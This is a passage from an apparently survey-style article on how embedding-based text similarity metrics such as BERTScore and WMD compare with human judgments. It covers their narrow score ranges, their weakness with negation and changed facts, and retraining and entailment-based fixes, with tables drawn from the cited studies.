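The next table covers all thirteen metrics. The first two columns show how well each metric's averages for the fourteen sets agree with the human averages, by value and by rank. The last column shows how stable the zero point is, giving the range of a metric's averages over the unrelated sets as a percentage of its range over all fourteen. A low percentage means unrelated pairs score about the same whatever their source.

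| Metric | Correlation with people | Rank correlation | Spread of unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMD | **0.92** | **0.89** | 12.3% |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.80 | 19.5% |
| chrF (shared runs of letters) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 17.2% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 33.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 0.83 | 33.4% |
| Number of shared words | 0.89 | 0.80 | 23.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.82 | 23.1% |
| Distance between nouns | 0.87 | 0.72 | 37.0% |
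| ROUGE-2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 4.5% |
| ELMo distance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 53.3% |
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.84 | **0.2%** |
| Cosine, FastText vectors | 0.52 | 0.65 | 86.3% |
| Cosine, word2vec vectors | 0.46 | 0.64 | 88.6% |

BLEU has the steadiest zero point because it gives practically every unrelated pair a 0. But it also gives pairs from the Paraphrase Database, which people rated 3.60, an average of only 0.01, so its stable zero barely helps separate these paraphrases from unrelated pairs.

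### Checking the winner

WMD ranked first on both correlations, and Yamshchikov and colleagues recommend it for judging rewordings. But the WMD of 0.34 reported for unrelated pairs from the Paraphrase Database can't be right, because it would make them closer in meaning than any of the reworded sets.

The paper's other results show that this is a misprint, probably for 1.34. Yamshchikov and colleagues rank this set last by WMD, as the least similar of the fourteen. The spread of the unrelated sets would be 100% with 0.34, but it is about 14% (0.11/0.80) with 1.34, close to the published 12.3%. The correlation with human judgments, recalculated from the averages in the table, is 0.65 with 0.34 and 0.93 with 1.34, and the published figure is 0.92. The error therefore affects only the printed table, and WMD still ranks first.

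WMD ranks first, but it leads METEOR, which counts shared words and synonyms, by only 0.01. Nearly all of the 0.92 correlation with human ratings comes from the wide gap between reworded and unrelated pairs. Among the seven reworded sets alone, the correlation falls to about 0.1 for both WMD and BERTScore.

The main reason is the Yelp set, which pairs restaurant reviews with versions that give the opposite verdict. People rated these pairs lowest of all the reworded sets, but the pairs' BERTScore of 0.92 is above the average for reworded pairs, and WMD places them closer together than the Paralex questions. Yamshchikov and colleagues conclude that people treat an opinion as part of a text's meaning, not its style. Without the Yelp set, WMD's correlation rises to about 0.4, still far below the correlation of 0.92. Recognizing unrelated pairs is easy, so success at it is weak evidence that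 a metric can tell a good rewording from a mediocre one.

### The same narrow range in 2026

BERTScore's narrow range still causes trouble. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, gave four language models questions from Greek school and university entrance examinations. They scored the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with a language-model judge, Gemma 3 27B, which had the official solution and a grading scheme. These are the averages for 891 questions from the university examinations, in percent:

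| Model | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9 | **75.5** |
| Gemma-4-26B | **66.9** | 74.0 |
| KriKri-8B (adapted to Greek) | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 30.8 |

The judge's grades span 45 points, while BERTScore spans 3. Stretching BERTScore's range wouldn't make the two agree, because they also rank the models differently. Qwen, which the judge graded highest, has the lowest BERTScore, and Llama has the second highest although its grade from the judge was less than half of Qwen's. On the 221 open-ended questions from the school examinations, BERTScore ranged only from 67.1 to 71.3 but ranked the models in the same order as the judge, so a wider scale would have made the correct ranking easier to see.

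Llama's wrong answer to one mathematics question got a BERTScore of 0.70 (0.71 in the paper's appendix), higher than its mathematics average of 0.66, although the judge gave it 0. In the question, Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. He gives her some, which doubles her total and leaves him with three more than she has. The correct answer is that Orpheus started with 21 and Hypatia with 6. Llama answered 15 and 12, the amounts after the gift. The official solution also works out those amounts, so the wrong numbers appear in the reference too.

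The judge also made mistakes, such as giving a quarter of the marks to a wrong answer about an Ancient Greek pronoun. But leniency is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap between the best and worst models.

*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that in story generation, too, BERTScore varied much less than grades from three language-model judges. The researchers asked 32 systems to write, illustrate and voice the next page of a children's book, for 900 pages. The systems' average BERTScores for the text, multiplied by 10, ran from 8.02 to 9.08, and all but two systems scored between 8.68 and 8.82. Their average grades from the judges ran from 3.30 to 9.39.

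When researchers take a plain average of several metrics, those whose scores vary little between systems have little effect on the total. Hyeon and colleagues' overall score averages seven components, giving BERTScore and the text judges the same nominal weight. But the standard deviation across systems was 0.15 for BERTScore and 1.82 for the text judges, so a typical difference between two systems in the judges' scores changes the total about twelve times as much as a typical difference in BERTScore. BERTScore accounted for 1.6% of the variation in the total, compared with 28.8% for the text judges, and removing it moved no system by more than two places in the ranking.

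Standardizing each component (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) would even out the contributions. This would not necessarily improve the score, because it would also amplify the effect of anything else the metric responds to, such as text length. In this test, longer texts tended to have lower BERTScores, with a correlation of −0.39. The original pages averaged 107 characters, and the three largest language models wrote more than twice as much. Dynin-Omni had the highest BERTScore and averaged 143 characters, but the text judges gave it only 6.2, compared with about 9.4 for GPT-5.4.

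### Stretching the scale by hand

O'Neill and Bollegala faced the same problem earlier, in *Learning to Evaluate Neural Language Models*. They argued that perplexity is too strict a test of a language model because it gives no credit for predicting a synonym of the next word. Instead, they had the model predict each word from the real words before it, joined the predictions together, and compared the result with the actual text. They made this comparison using WMD, converted to a similarity, and several pretrained sentence encoders, including InferSent and skip-thought.

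They trained five models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. Two of the models used scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces real words with the model's own predictions during training. The fifth was a Transformer, the design behind BERT and later language models. These are the results on the test set:

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | WMD similarity | InferSent | Skip-thought |
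|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 86.1 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 |
| GRU, scheduled sampling | 82.1 | 80.2 | 90.1 | **93.7** |
| LSTM | 83.3 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| LSTM, scheduled sampling | 81.1 | **82.8** | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| Transformer | **79.8** | 76.3 | **91.5** | 89.5 |

The Transformer had the best perplexity and the lowest WMD similarity, but it ranked first on InferSent similarity. On the validation set, the plain GRU had the lowest WMD similarity instead. On a second collection, WikiText-2, the Transformer again had the best perplexity, but its WMD similarity was the second highest of the five models. O'Neill and Bollegala collected no human ratings, so their experiment shows that the metrics rank the models differently but not which ranking better reflects meaning.

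Because the similarities were high and close together, O'Neill and Bollegala stretched them. For the average cosine s between predicted and actual words, they used

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s/τ + b))

with τ = 0.1 and b = 8, both set by hand. This is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at s = 0.8. They give the example that a cosine of 0.82 becomes a score of 0.8, but with these settings the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. Reaching 0.8 takes a cosine of about 0.94. Even a perfect prediction, with a cosine of 1, scores only 0.88.

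A curve like this never changes the order of two individual outputs, but it can change the order of two systems' average scores. Suppose system A produces two outputs with cosines of 0.50 and 0.90, and both of system B's outputs have a cosine of 0.72. B has the higher average, 0.72 compared with 0.70. If the curve is applied to each output before averaging, A gets 0.05 and 0.73, which average 0.39, and B gets 0.31 for both. A now ranks higher because its one very good output scores more than B's two fair ones combined. A developer may want this, but it is a decision about quality, and here it would depend on two constants that nobody had checked against readers' opinions. Linear rescaling, which BERTScore uses, can't reverse the order of the averages.

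### How many references

A score also depends on how many references there are and how the metric combines them. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this with 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, where people ask for opinions and stories. They used all the direct replies to each question as references, with a median of 14 replies per question and a mean of 56. Five language models with 7 to 10 billion parameters each wrote a short answer. To find the baseline score for a mismatched answer, they also compared every set of replies with an answer to a different question.

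For BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, they followed the usual practice of keeping only the score with the best-matching reply. This raises the zero point, the score a mismatched answer typically gets. If a mismatched answer scores 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85 against three replies, it gets 0.85, and adding a fourth reply can raise that score but not lower it. With so many replies, one is likely to share some phrases with almost any answer. On BLEU-1, which counts only single words, genuine answers scored between 21 and 23 out of 100, and mismatched ones scored nearly 17.

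The cosine similarity score is an average over all the replies. The five models scored between 28.6 and 29.2 out of 100, while mismatched answers scored only 4.7, a much clearer separation. In open-ended tasks, however, averaging gives little credit to an answer that matches one reply perfectly if the other thirteen people said something else. MoverScore was also averaged over the replies, and genuine answers scored between −2.1 and −0.8, while mismatched ones scored −6.7. A negative score only means that the average distance was greater than 1.

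One reference is a weak standard because a second competent person would often have written something quite different. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) compared human reviews of the same paper with each other for 303 submissions to three machine-learning conferences. The average BERTScore was only about 12 to 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. These must be rescaled scores, since raw scores from the same network, RoBERTa-large, are normally above 80 even for unrelated sentences. A generated review that scored 15 would therefore be about as close to the human reviews as they are to each other.

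A higher similarity score doesn't necessarily mean a better review, either. Of the four review systems in the comparison, AgentReview was the most similar to the human reviewers. But when Teo and colleagues had a language model turn its reviews into grades, they barely correlated with the human grades (0.01 to 0.20, depending on the conference). Their own system was less similar to the reviewers on most measures, yet its grades correlated at 0.43 to 0.59. It also detected more than 70% of the most serious contradictions that they had planted in papers, about four times as many as the next-best system, though part of that lead came from using a different language model.

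### A worked rescaling

Zhang and colleagues added rescaling to their BERTScore software after users complained that good and bad texts got nearly the same numbers with RoBERTa. The documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13*, includes a set of example sentences with a raw F1 of 0.9593 and a rescaled F1 of 0.7590. These two numbers imply a baseline b of 0.831 for unrelated sentences:

(0.9593 − 0.8312)/(1 − 0.8312) = 0.1281/0.1688 = 0.759

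This baseline is a general zero, and it may be too low for a particular task. The Reddit experiment used a different layer of the network, for which the published numbers imply a baseline of 0.817. But the mismatched Reddit answers averaged 0.8425. They share an informal style with the replies, and each had many chances to find a good match. Using 0.8425 as the baseline instead gives a third set of scores:

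| Answers | Raw F1 | Baseline 0.817 | Baseline 0.8425 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.866 | 0.266 | 0.149 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 0.853 | 0.198 | 0.069 |
| Mismatched | 0.8425 | 0.138 | 0 |

Qwen's score is 1% higher than Granite's in the first column, about a third higher in the second and more than twice as high in the third. The answers are the same in all three columns, so a percentage difference between two BERTScores means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

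A baseline can't show why Qwen is ahead. Qwen's answers averaged 12 words and Granite's 32, although both models had the same instructions, and a short answer is easier to match to a short reply. Krishnappa and colleagues found that the largest gap between models on F1, between Qwen and Granite, was 0.53 standard deviations. After they removed the effect of length, no two models were more than 0.11 apart. A developer could partly correct for length by using each model's mismatched answers to calculate a separate zero point for that model.

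The top of the scale needs adjusting too. A rescaled score of 1 requires a copy of the reference, which is the wrong target when two good reviewers reach only about 0.15. A more useful upper end is the average similarity between human texts:

score = (candidate − unrelated)/(human − unrelated)

Suppose reviews of different papers average 0.05 after the standard rescaling, a generated review gets 0.10, and two human reviews of the same paper average 0.15. The generated review's new score is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.15 − 0.05) = 0.5, halfway between a review of the wrong paper and a second human review. With a baseline of 0.831, the three raw scores would be 0.839, 0.848 and 0.856, so the two averages would be only 0.017 apart.

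## Changes of meaning that similarity scores miss

Rescaling can spread similarity scores out, but it doesn't help when a false sentence scores higher than a true one. Small edits often cause this, because adding "not" or changing one number can make a true statement false while keeping almost all its words. A faithful paraphrase usually changes far more of them.

| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
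| Negation | Jan goes to work | Jan does not go to work |
| Opposite word | Withhold the study drug | Administer the study drug |
| Swapped roles | The snake bites the tiger | The tiger bites the snake |
| Changed quantity | Blood pressure is 120/80 | Blood pressure is 180/110 |
| Weakened obligation | Staff must report injuries | Staff should report injuries |
| Wrong name | The capital is Paris | The capital is Madrid |

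In some languages, an even smaller change can reverse a sentence's meaning. Makaiová and colleagues note that adding a two-letter prefix to the verb, which changes "chodí" to "nechodí", negates the Czech sentence for "Jan goes to work".

Two texts can get a high similarity score even when their meanings differ. "An apple a day doesn't keep the doctor away" has a BERTScore of 0.98 against the original proverb in *Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz and Lozano, 2023). In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an instruction to withhold a drug from patients with chest tightness has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with an instruction to administer it. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, and the average cosine between the original and changed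 versions was 0.91. An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one says "may be" and the other "may very well be". Their cosine is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

### Why the vectors barely move

A simplified encoder shows part of the reason. Suppose a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Adding "not" to a sentence of ten words gives a cosine of √(10/11) = 0.95 with the original. With 40 words, it is √(40/41) = 0.99. Replacing five of the ten words with synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.7 to the word it replaces, gives (5 + 5 × 0.7)/10 = 0.85, so the paraphrase scores lower than the negation.

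Real encoders are more flexible, since "not" can change the vectors of all the other words too. How much it changes them depends on training, which does little to make the change large. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to learning from context, because a sentence and its negation occur in similar contexts. The same is true of "Paris" and "Madrid", and of "withhold" and "administer", which both appear near "drug" and "patient". "Must" and "should" fit the same position in a sentence and differ only in force. In a deployed check that Frias audited, weakened obligations were among the hardest changes to detect.

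Swapping who does what to whom leaves the words of a sentence unchanged, so only their context can distinguish the two versions. Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish them. Similarity scores can miss changed numbers for a different reason. Deng, Duan and colleagues (*Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, 2025) think that training focuses on the overall meaning of a passage and that models should not treat numbers like ordinary words.

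Human similarity ratings can reinforce a metric's tendency to miss changes of meaning. In SICK, for example, contradictory sentence pairs have fairly high ratings. Training with random negatives also reinforces this tendency, because a model can usually pick out a sentence's partner from a batch of unrelated sentences by topic alone.

### Tests of one change at a time

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared each sentence with its negation and with a second sentence that people had rated for similarity. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the near-paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth gave both 0.95.

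Over the whole dataset, sentences were closer to their negations than to very dissimilar sentences in 99% of cases. This may be acceptable, because a negation at least concerns the same subject. More worryingly, sentences were also closer to their negations than to nearly equivalent sentences in about 23% of cases. On average, the models rated negations about as similar as sentences that people would rate between 3 and 4 out of 5.

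Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, compared several kinds of change. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one element of the graph, and turns the result back into text. They then checked how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase, across 29 embedding models:

| Change | Altered sentence ties or wins |
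|---|---|
| Opposite word | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Swapped roles | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| More general word ("animal" for "snake") | 9% |

The results depended heavily on the paraphrases. Li and colleagues gave each model one overall score, where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.97 when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, but between 0.34 and 0.80 when ChatGPT had written the paraphrases in more varied wording.

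*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the test to more than 275 languages. For example, the encoder has to place a Romansh sentence closer to its correct English translation than to an altered one. Here negation was the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles, opposite words and more general words were harder. A plausible explanation is that the Romansh sentence shares few words with either English version, so word overlap favors neither. The two studies also filtered their altered sentences differently. Li and colleagues kept only clear contradictions, which probably removed the subtler cases where a word was replaced with a more general one.

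When Michail and colleagues changed one sentence in a paragraph, accuracy was 15% to 16% lower than for single sentences. A metric that compresses a long answer into one vector is therefore more likely to miss a single false statement.

Deng and colleagues tested how well 13 embedding models handle numbers, using 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, here a stake of 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models reached 56% and smaller encoders 51%. Accuracy was 62% for numbers like 0.8 but no better than guessing for four-digit integers. This test is harder than scoring against a reference, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a metric only has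 to distinguish 5 from 20.

### Separating wording from meaning

In most such tests, the sentence with the wrong meaning also has the more similar wording. A low result can therefore mean that the encoder ignores meaning, or that it represents meaning but gives wording more weight. Frias designed a small measurement study to distinguish the two. Each original text has four variants, which combine the same or the opposite decision with close or distant wording. Here is an invented example for the instruction "Delete the log files after the backup", with made-up cosines:

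| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | "Delete the log files following the backup": 0.97 | "Once everything is copied, erase the activity records": 0.75 |
| **Opposite decision** | "Keep the log files after the backup": 0.92 | "Once everything is copied, preserve the activity records": 0.68 |

The wording is equally close within a column, so comparing the cosines there tests meaning. Comparing them within a row tests wording, because the decision is the same. In this example the encoder gets both comparisons right.

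Frias tested seven encoders in nine configurations on 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. Within rows, cosine separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000 in every configuration. Within columns, the AUROC was between 0.440 and 0.815, or from roughly chance to moderately good.

These two ranges exaggerate the difference, because Frias made the wording either very close or very distant. When the comparison covered only small differences in wording, the median AUROC for wording fell to 0.72 and 0.74 on the two tasks, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for meaning. So a small change in wording affected the ranking about as reliably as a reversed decision did.

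### How a careless test goes wrong

People writing test cases by hand tend to reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two and to paraphrase it by rewriting all of it. Frias measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full rewrites.

A test built this way compares the bottom left cell of the table with the top right one. The opposite instruction scores 0.92 and the faithful rewrite scores 0.75, so the AUROC for meaning is 0, even though the same encoder ranked both columns correctly. When Frias compared these two cells in the real data, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest.

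When reversals and paraphrases overlap equally in wording with the original, their ranking depends on what the vectors encode about meaning. Under this condition, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, separated complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. An early comparison by Frias, which did not control for overlap, seemed to show that reversals always moved the vector less than paraphrases did. With equal overlap, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

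A test that compares negated sentences that keep the reference's wording with paraphrases that change it can still help predict how a metric will perform in use, if real errors and paraphrases differ in the same way. But it's poor evidence that an encoder cannot represent negation.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, pairs each text with a faithful rewrite and with a near-copy containing one false fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. A small encoder scored the false near-copy as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. But the rewrites averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for both the originals and the near-copies, and the encoder's bias toward the near-copy grew with the length of the rewrite. The 99.58% figure therefore reflects differences in length and style as well as in facts.

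*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses a simpler control for wording. It inserts "not" into one copy of a sentence and a meaningless addition of the same length at the same position in another. If both changes move the vector equally far, the encoder is responding only to the extra text.

### Fixed cutoffs

Many programs apply a fixed cutoff to cosine to get a yes-or-no decision. In the example about log files, a cutoff of 0.8 accepts both texts with close wording and rejects both with distant wording, so it is right for two of the four. A correct cutoff would have to be between 0.92 and 0.97 for close wording and between 0.68 and 0.75 for distant wording. In Frias's data, the best cutoffs for the two kinds of wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

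LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes an answer grader with a default similarity cutoff of 0.8. On Frias's texts, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. These rates depend on the mix of texts, and half of the wrong answers had close wording by design.

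Frias also tried adjusting the cutoff for word overlap. This gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and altered texts) of 0.75 on one set of instructions, but only 0.53 on another from a separate writing session. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. A better encoder with the same cutoff did no better than guessing on either set.

The study is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell. One annotator labeled the pairs, and most are short instructions that a single language model generated. The confidence interval for bge's best result, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The strong influence of wording appeared in all nine configurations, so it is well supported, but the ranking of the encoders is much less certain.

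### Training metrics on negation

*Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves* (2022) tested five metrics, including BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT, and found that none handled negation properly. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), Anschütz, Lozano and Groh trained two metrics to handle negation. They collected 68,780 sentence pairs, half paraphrases with a target score of 1 and half negations with a target score of 0. They used these pairs, along with rated translations, to retrain a small version of BLEURT and a sentence encoder called MPNet.

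The table shows how strongly each metric reacted to errors in translations from DEMETR. A higher number means a larger drop in the score:

| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite word | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
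| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Both retrained metrics react much more strongly to negation. They also improved on opposite words, which suggests that they learned more than to detect "not". They didn't improve on numbers, and NegMPNet became less sensitive to wrong names. NegBLEURT hardly reacts to shuffled words, probably because it started from a very small network with the same weakness.

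Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on a wider range of negations, such as "no", "never", "un-" and opposite verbs. Before retraining, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Retraining lowered the first cosine to 0.39 and raised the second to 0.85. On NevIR, a search test with pairs of queries and documents that differ in negation, the share of pairs where the model ranked the documents correctly for both queries rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so the original encoder did worse than chance, probably because it often ranked the same document first for both queries.

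The training lowered average scores from 43.1 to 35.8 on general search tasks and from 43.7 to 36.9 on clustering. It also treated hedged sentences as good matches for their unhedged versions, for example pairing "I will probably go to school" with "I will go to school". This helps the encoder distinguish hedging from negation, but it also teaches the encoder to overlook weakening such as a change from "must" to "should".

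Cao left the encoder unchanged and reweighted its output instead. Cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension of the vectors, so one can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Let v_k be the average amount by which dimension k adds more to a sentence's cosine with its paraphrase than to its cosine with a negation. After scaling so that the largest v_k is 1, each dimension gets a weight proportional to

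e^(a × v_k)

where a larger a gives negation more influence. Cao tested this on a set where the right paraphrase may combine a negation with an opposite word, so that penalizing every "not" would fail. With weights learned from 1,000 examples, the average accuracy of eight encoders rose from 59% to 75%, and guessing would give 33%. The original vectors must already have contained much of the necessary information, which fits Frias's result for the best encoders.

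### Testing whether each text implies the other

An entailment model takes two texts together and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the candidate and the reference each imply the other, they are equivalent. Unlike cosine similarity, this test can also detect when only one text implies the other.

*MENLI* (2022) uses entailment models as metrics, both alone and in a weighted average with BERT-based metrics. Suppose a negated candidate has a BERTScore of 0.98 and an entailment score of 0.02, while a paraphrase has 0.92 and 0.95. With equal weights, the negation scores 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.94, so the paraphrase correctly ranks higher. The combined metrics handled deliberate changes of meaning better and did well on standard tests. Entailment models alone were weaker on some translation tests, possibly because many of their training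 sentences are artificial, such as "A girl is playing on a piano".

Strict two-way entailment rejects many good answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the example of two answers, one saying that mitochondria produce energy for the cells and the other that they provide energy to cells in the body. The answers fail the two-way test even though their cosine similarity is 0.97. Hoche and colleagues found that when two correct answers had very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29.

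*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule that accepts a pair if neither direction is a contradiction and at least one is an entailment, so an answer can leave out minor details. But it also accepts a correct answer with an invented addition, as long as the reference doesn't contradict the addition.

In Frias's tests, an entailment model had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of instructions and 0.53 on the second, which was written separately. The second set had only ten faithful rewrites, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the lower score is weak evidence against entailment models in general.

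### Training on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to the same question. They had a language model answer each question several times, and a second model marked the answers as right or wrong. For a right answer a, another right answer p and a wrong answer n, the loss is

max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

The training loss reaches 0 only when the right answer is closer than the wrong one by at least 0.2. The encoder processes the question along with each answer, so it can learn which detail matters. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, only the word "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris" answers it.

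They used the encoder to detect unreliable answers by checking whether a model's repeated answers agree. Adding the encoder improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The experiment doesn't test scoring against a reference, though that involves the same comparison between two answers. They trained the encoder on the assumption that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, which is reasonable for questions about capital cities but not for open-ended generation.

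Adeola's training was similar but used whole passages. It required the faithful rewrite to score higher than the near-copy with one false fact. Correct rankings rose from 0.42% to 29.37%, so the near-copy still scored higher most of the time. The encoder also learned to penalize omissions, which is a problem for summaries. When it compared summaries with their source articles, the correlation between its similarity scores and expert ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. It gave one fully accurate summary about the footballer Yoshinori Muto a similarity of only 0.45, apparently because the article contained more details.

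## Agreement with human graders and language-model judges

Altered sentences have a known correct ranking because whoever made them knows which one is false, but ordinary model outputs don't, so human grades have to serve as the standard. Researchers can correlate a metric's scores with human grades text by text or average them for each system first, and the two correlations often differ widely.

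### Ranking texts and ranking systems

*MetaMetrics* (2024) describes both calculations. For a per-text correlation, put the scores of all texts from all systems in one list and correlate it with the list of human grades. For a per-system correlation, first average the scores and the grades of each system. In this invented example, three systems have each written three texts:

| System | Human grades | Average | Metric scores | Average |
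|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |

The per-system correlation is 1, but the per-text correlation over the nine texts is 0. Within each system, the metric ranks the texts backwards. A developer could use this metric to choose the best system, but not that system's best output.

Real metrics often show a milder version of this pattern. Averaging over many texts cancels out random errors but leaves consistent differences between systems. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU's correlations for translation into English were above 0.9 per system but below 0.5 per text. The paper suggests that the gap may also arise because a metric can recognize bad output but can't tell average output from good.

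A high per-system correlation can also come from easy comparisons. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of summarizers with similar ROUGE scores, the pairs researchers usually need to compare. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments fell to nearly 0. When there are few systems, per-system correlations may also not be statistically significant. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), every per-sentence correlation between metrics and human ratings was significant, but only one per-system correlation was.

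### Early warnings from dialogue and stories

The inventors of embedding metrics mostly reported good agreement with people on translations and captions, which are less open-ended than dialogue. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical-support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible next replies: a random one, one from each of three dialogue systems, and one by a person. The analysis used ratings from 23 volunteers, who judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how appropriate each reply was. These are the Spearman correlations per reply:

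| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for each word | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Most extreme value in each dimension | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-2 (up to two-word sequences) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The first three metrics use word2vec-style vectors, and the first of these matches words as BERTScore later did, but without taking context into account. No metric correlated significantly with human ratings on Ubuntu. BLEU-2 had the highest correlation on Twitter, but 100 replies are too few to be sure of its lead, and its correlation fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed stop words and punctuation. When they split the raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at about 0.95. That is a demanding standard, because an average of about a dozen people's ratings is much more reliable than a single rater's.

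A reply can be on topic and still be wrong. In one conversation, a Twitter user who is feeling sad asks whether a friend really wants to hear the long story. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day to listen. A candidate reply with the words "i'm just so happy for you" scored high on the embedding metrics, but people rated it low. Liu and colleagues suggest that these metrics measure how close a reply is to the topic of the reference.

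The same metrics showed clear statistical differences between the dialogue systems. On Ubuntu, for example, one system scored 0.58 and another 0.13 on the average of word vectors, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Without the human ratings, a researcher could easily have taken this gap for a difference in quality.

Embedding metrics can also reward copying. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, changed the second sentence of five-sentence stories and had models rewrite the last three sentences with as few edits as possible. If Pierre dresses up for Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, he no longer needs a black cape, but much of the story can stay the same. Raters answered three questions about each new ending. The table gives Pearson correlations for 800 endings, 300 of them by people and the rest by versions of GPT-2:

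| Metric | Fits the opening sentence | Keeps to the original plot | Respects the changed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Word Mover's Distance, as a similarity | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| The same, moving words and sentences | 0.28 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The human references keep most of the original ending, so a model that copies the original matches most of the reference. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, did this after training on human rewrites. Its endings had a BLEU score of 80 and a Word Mover's similarity of 20.9, compared with 65 and 17.0 for new human endings. But raters gave GPT 1.46 out of 3 for respecting the changed event, and gave people 2.52. A similar model, given a story in which Rob takes up the guitar instead of soccer, wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song".

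Only BERTScore had a positive correlation on the last question, and it was a weak one. The human endings had a slightly lower average BERTScore (63.6) than the GPT endings (64.2).

### Legal exams

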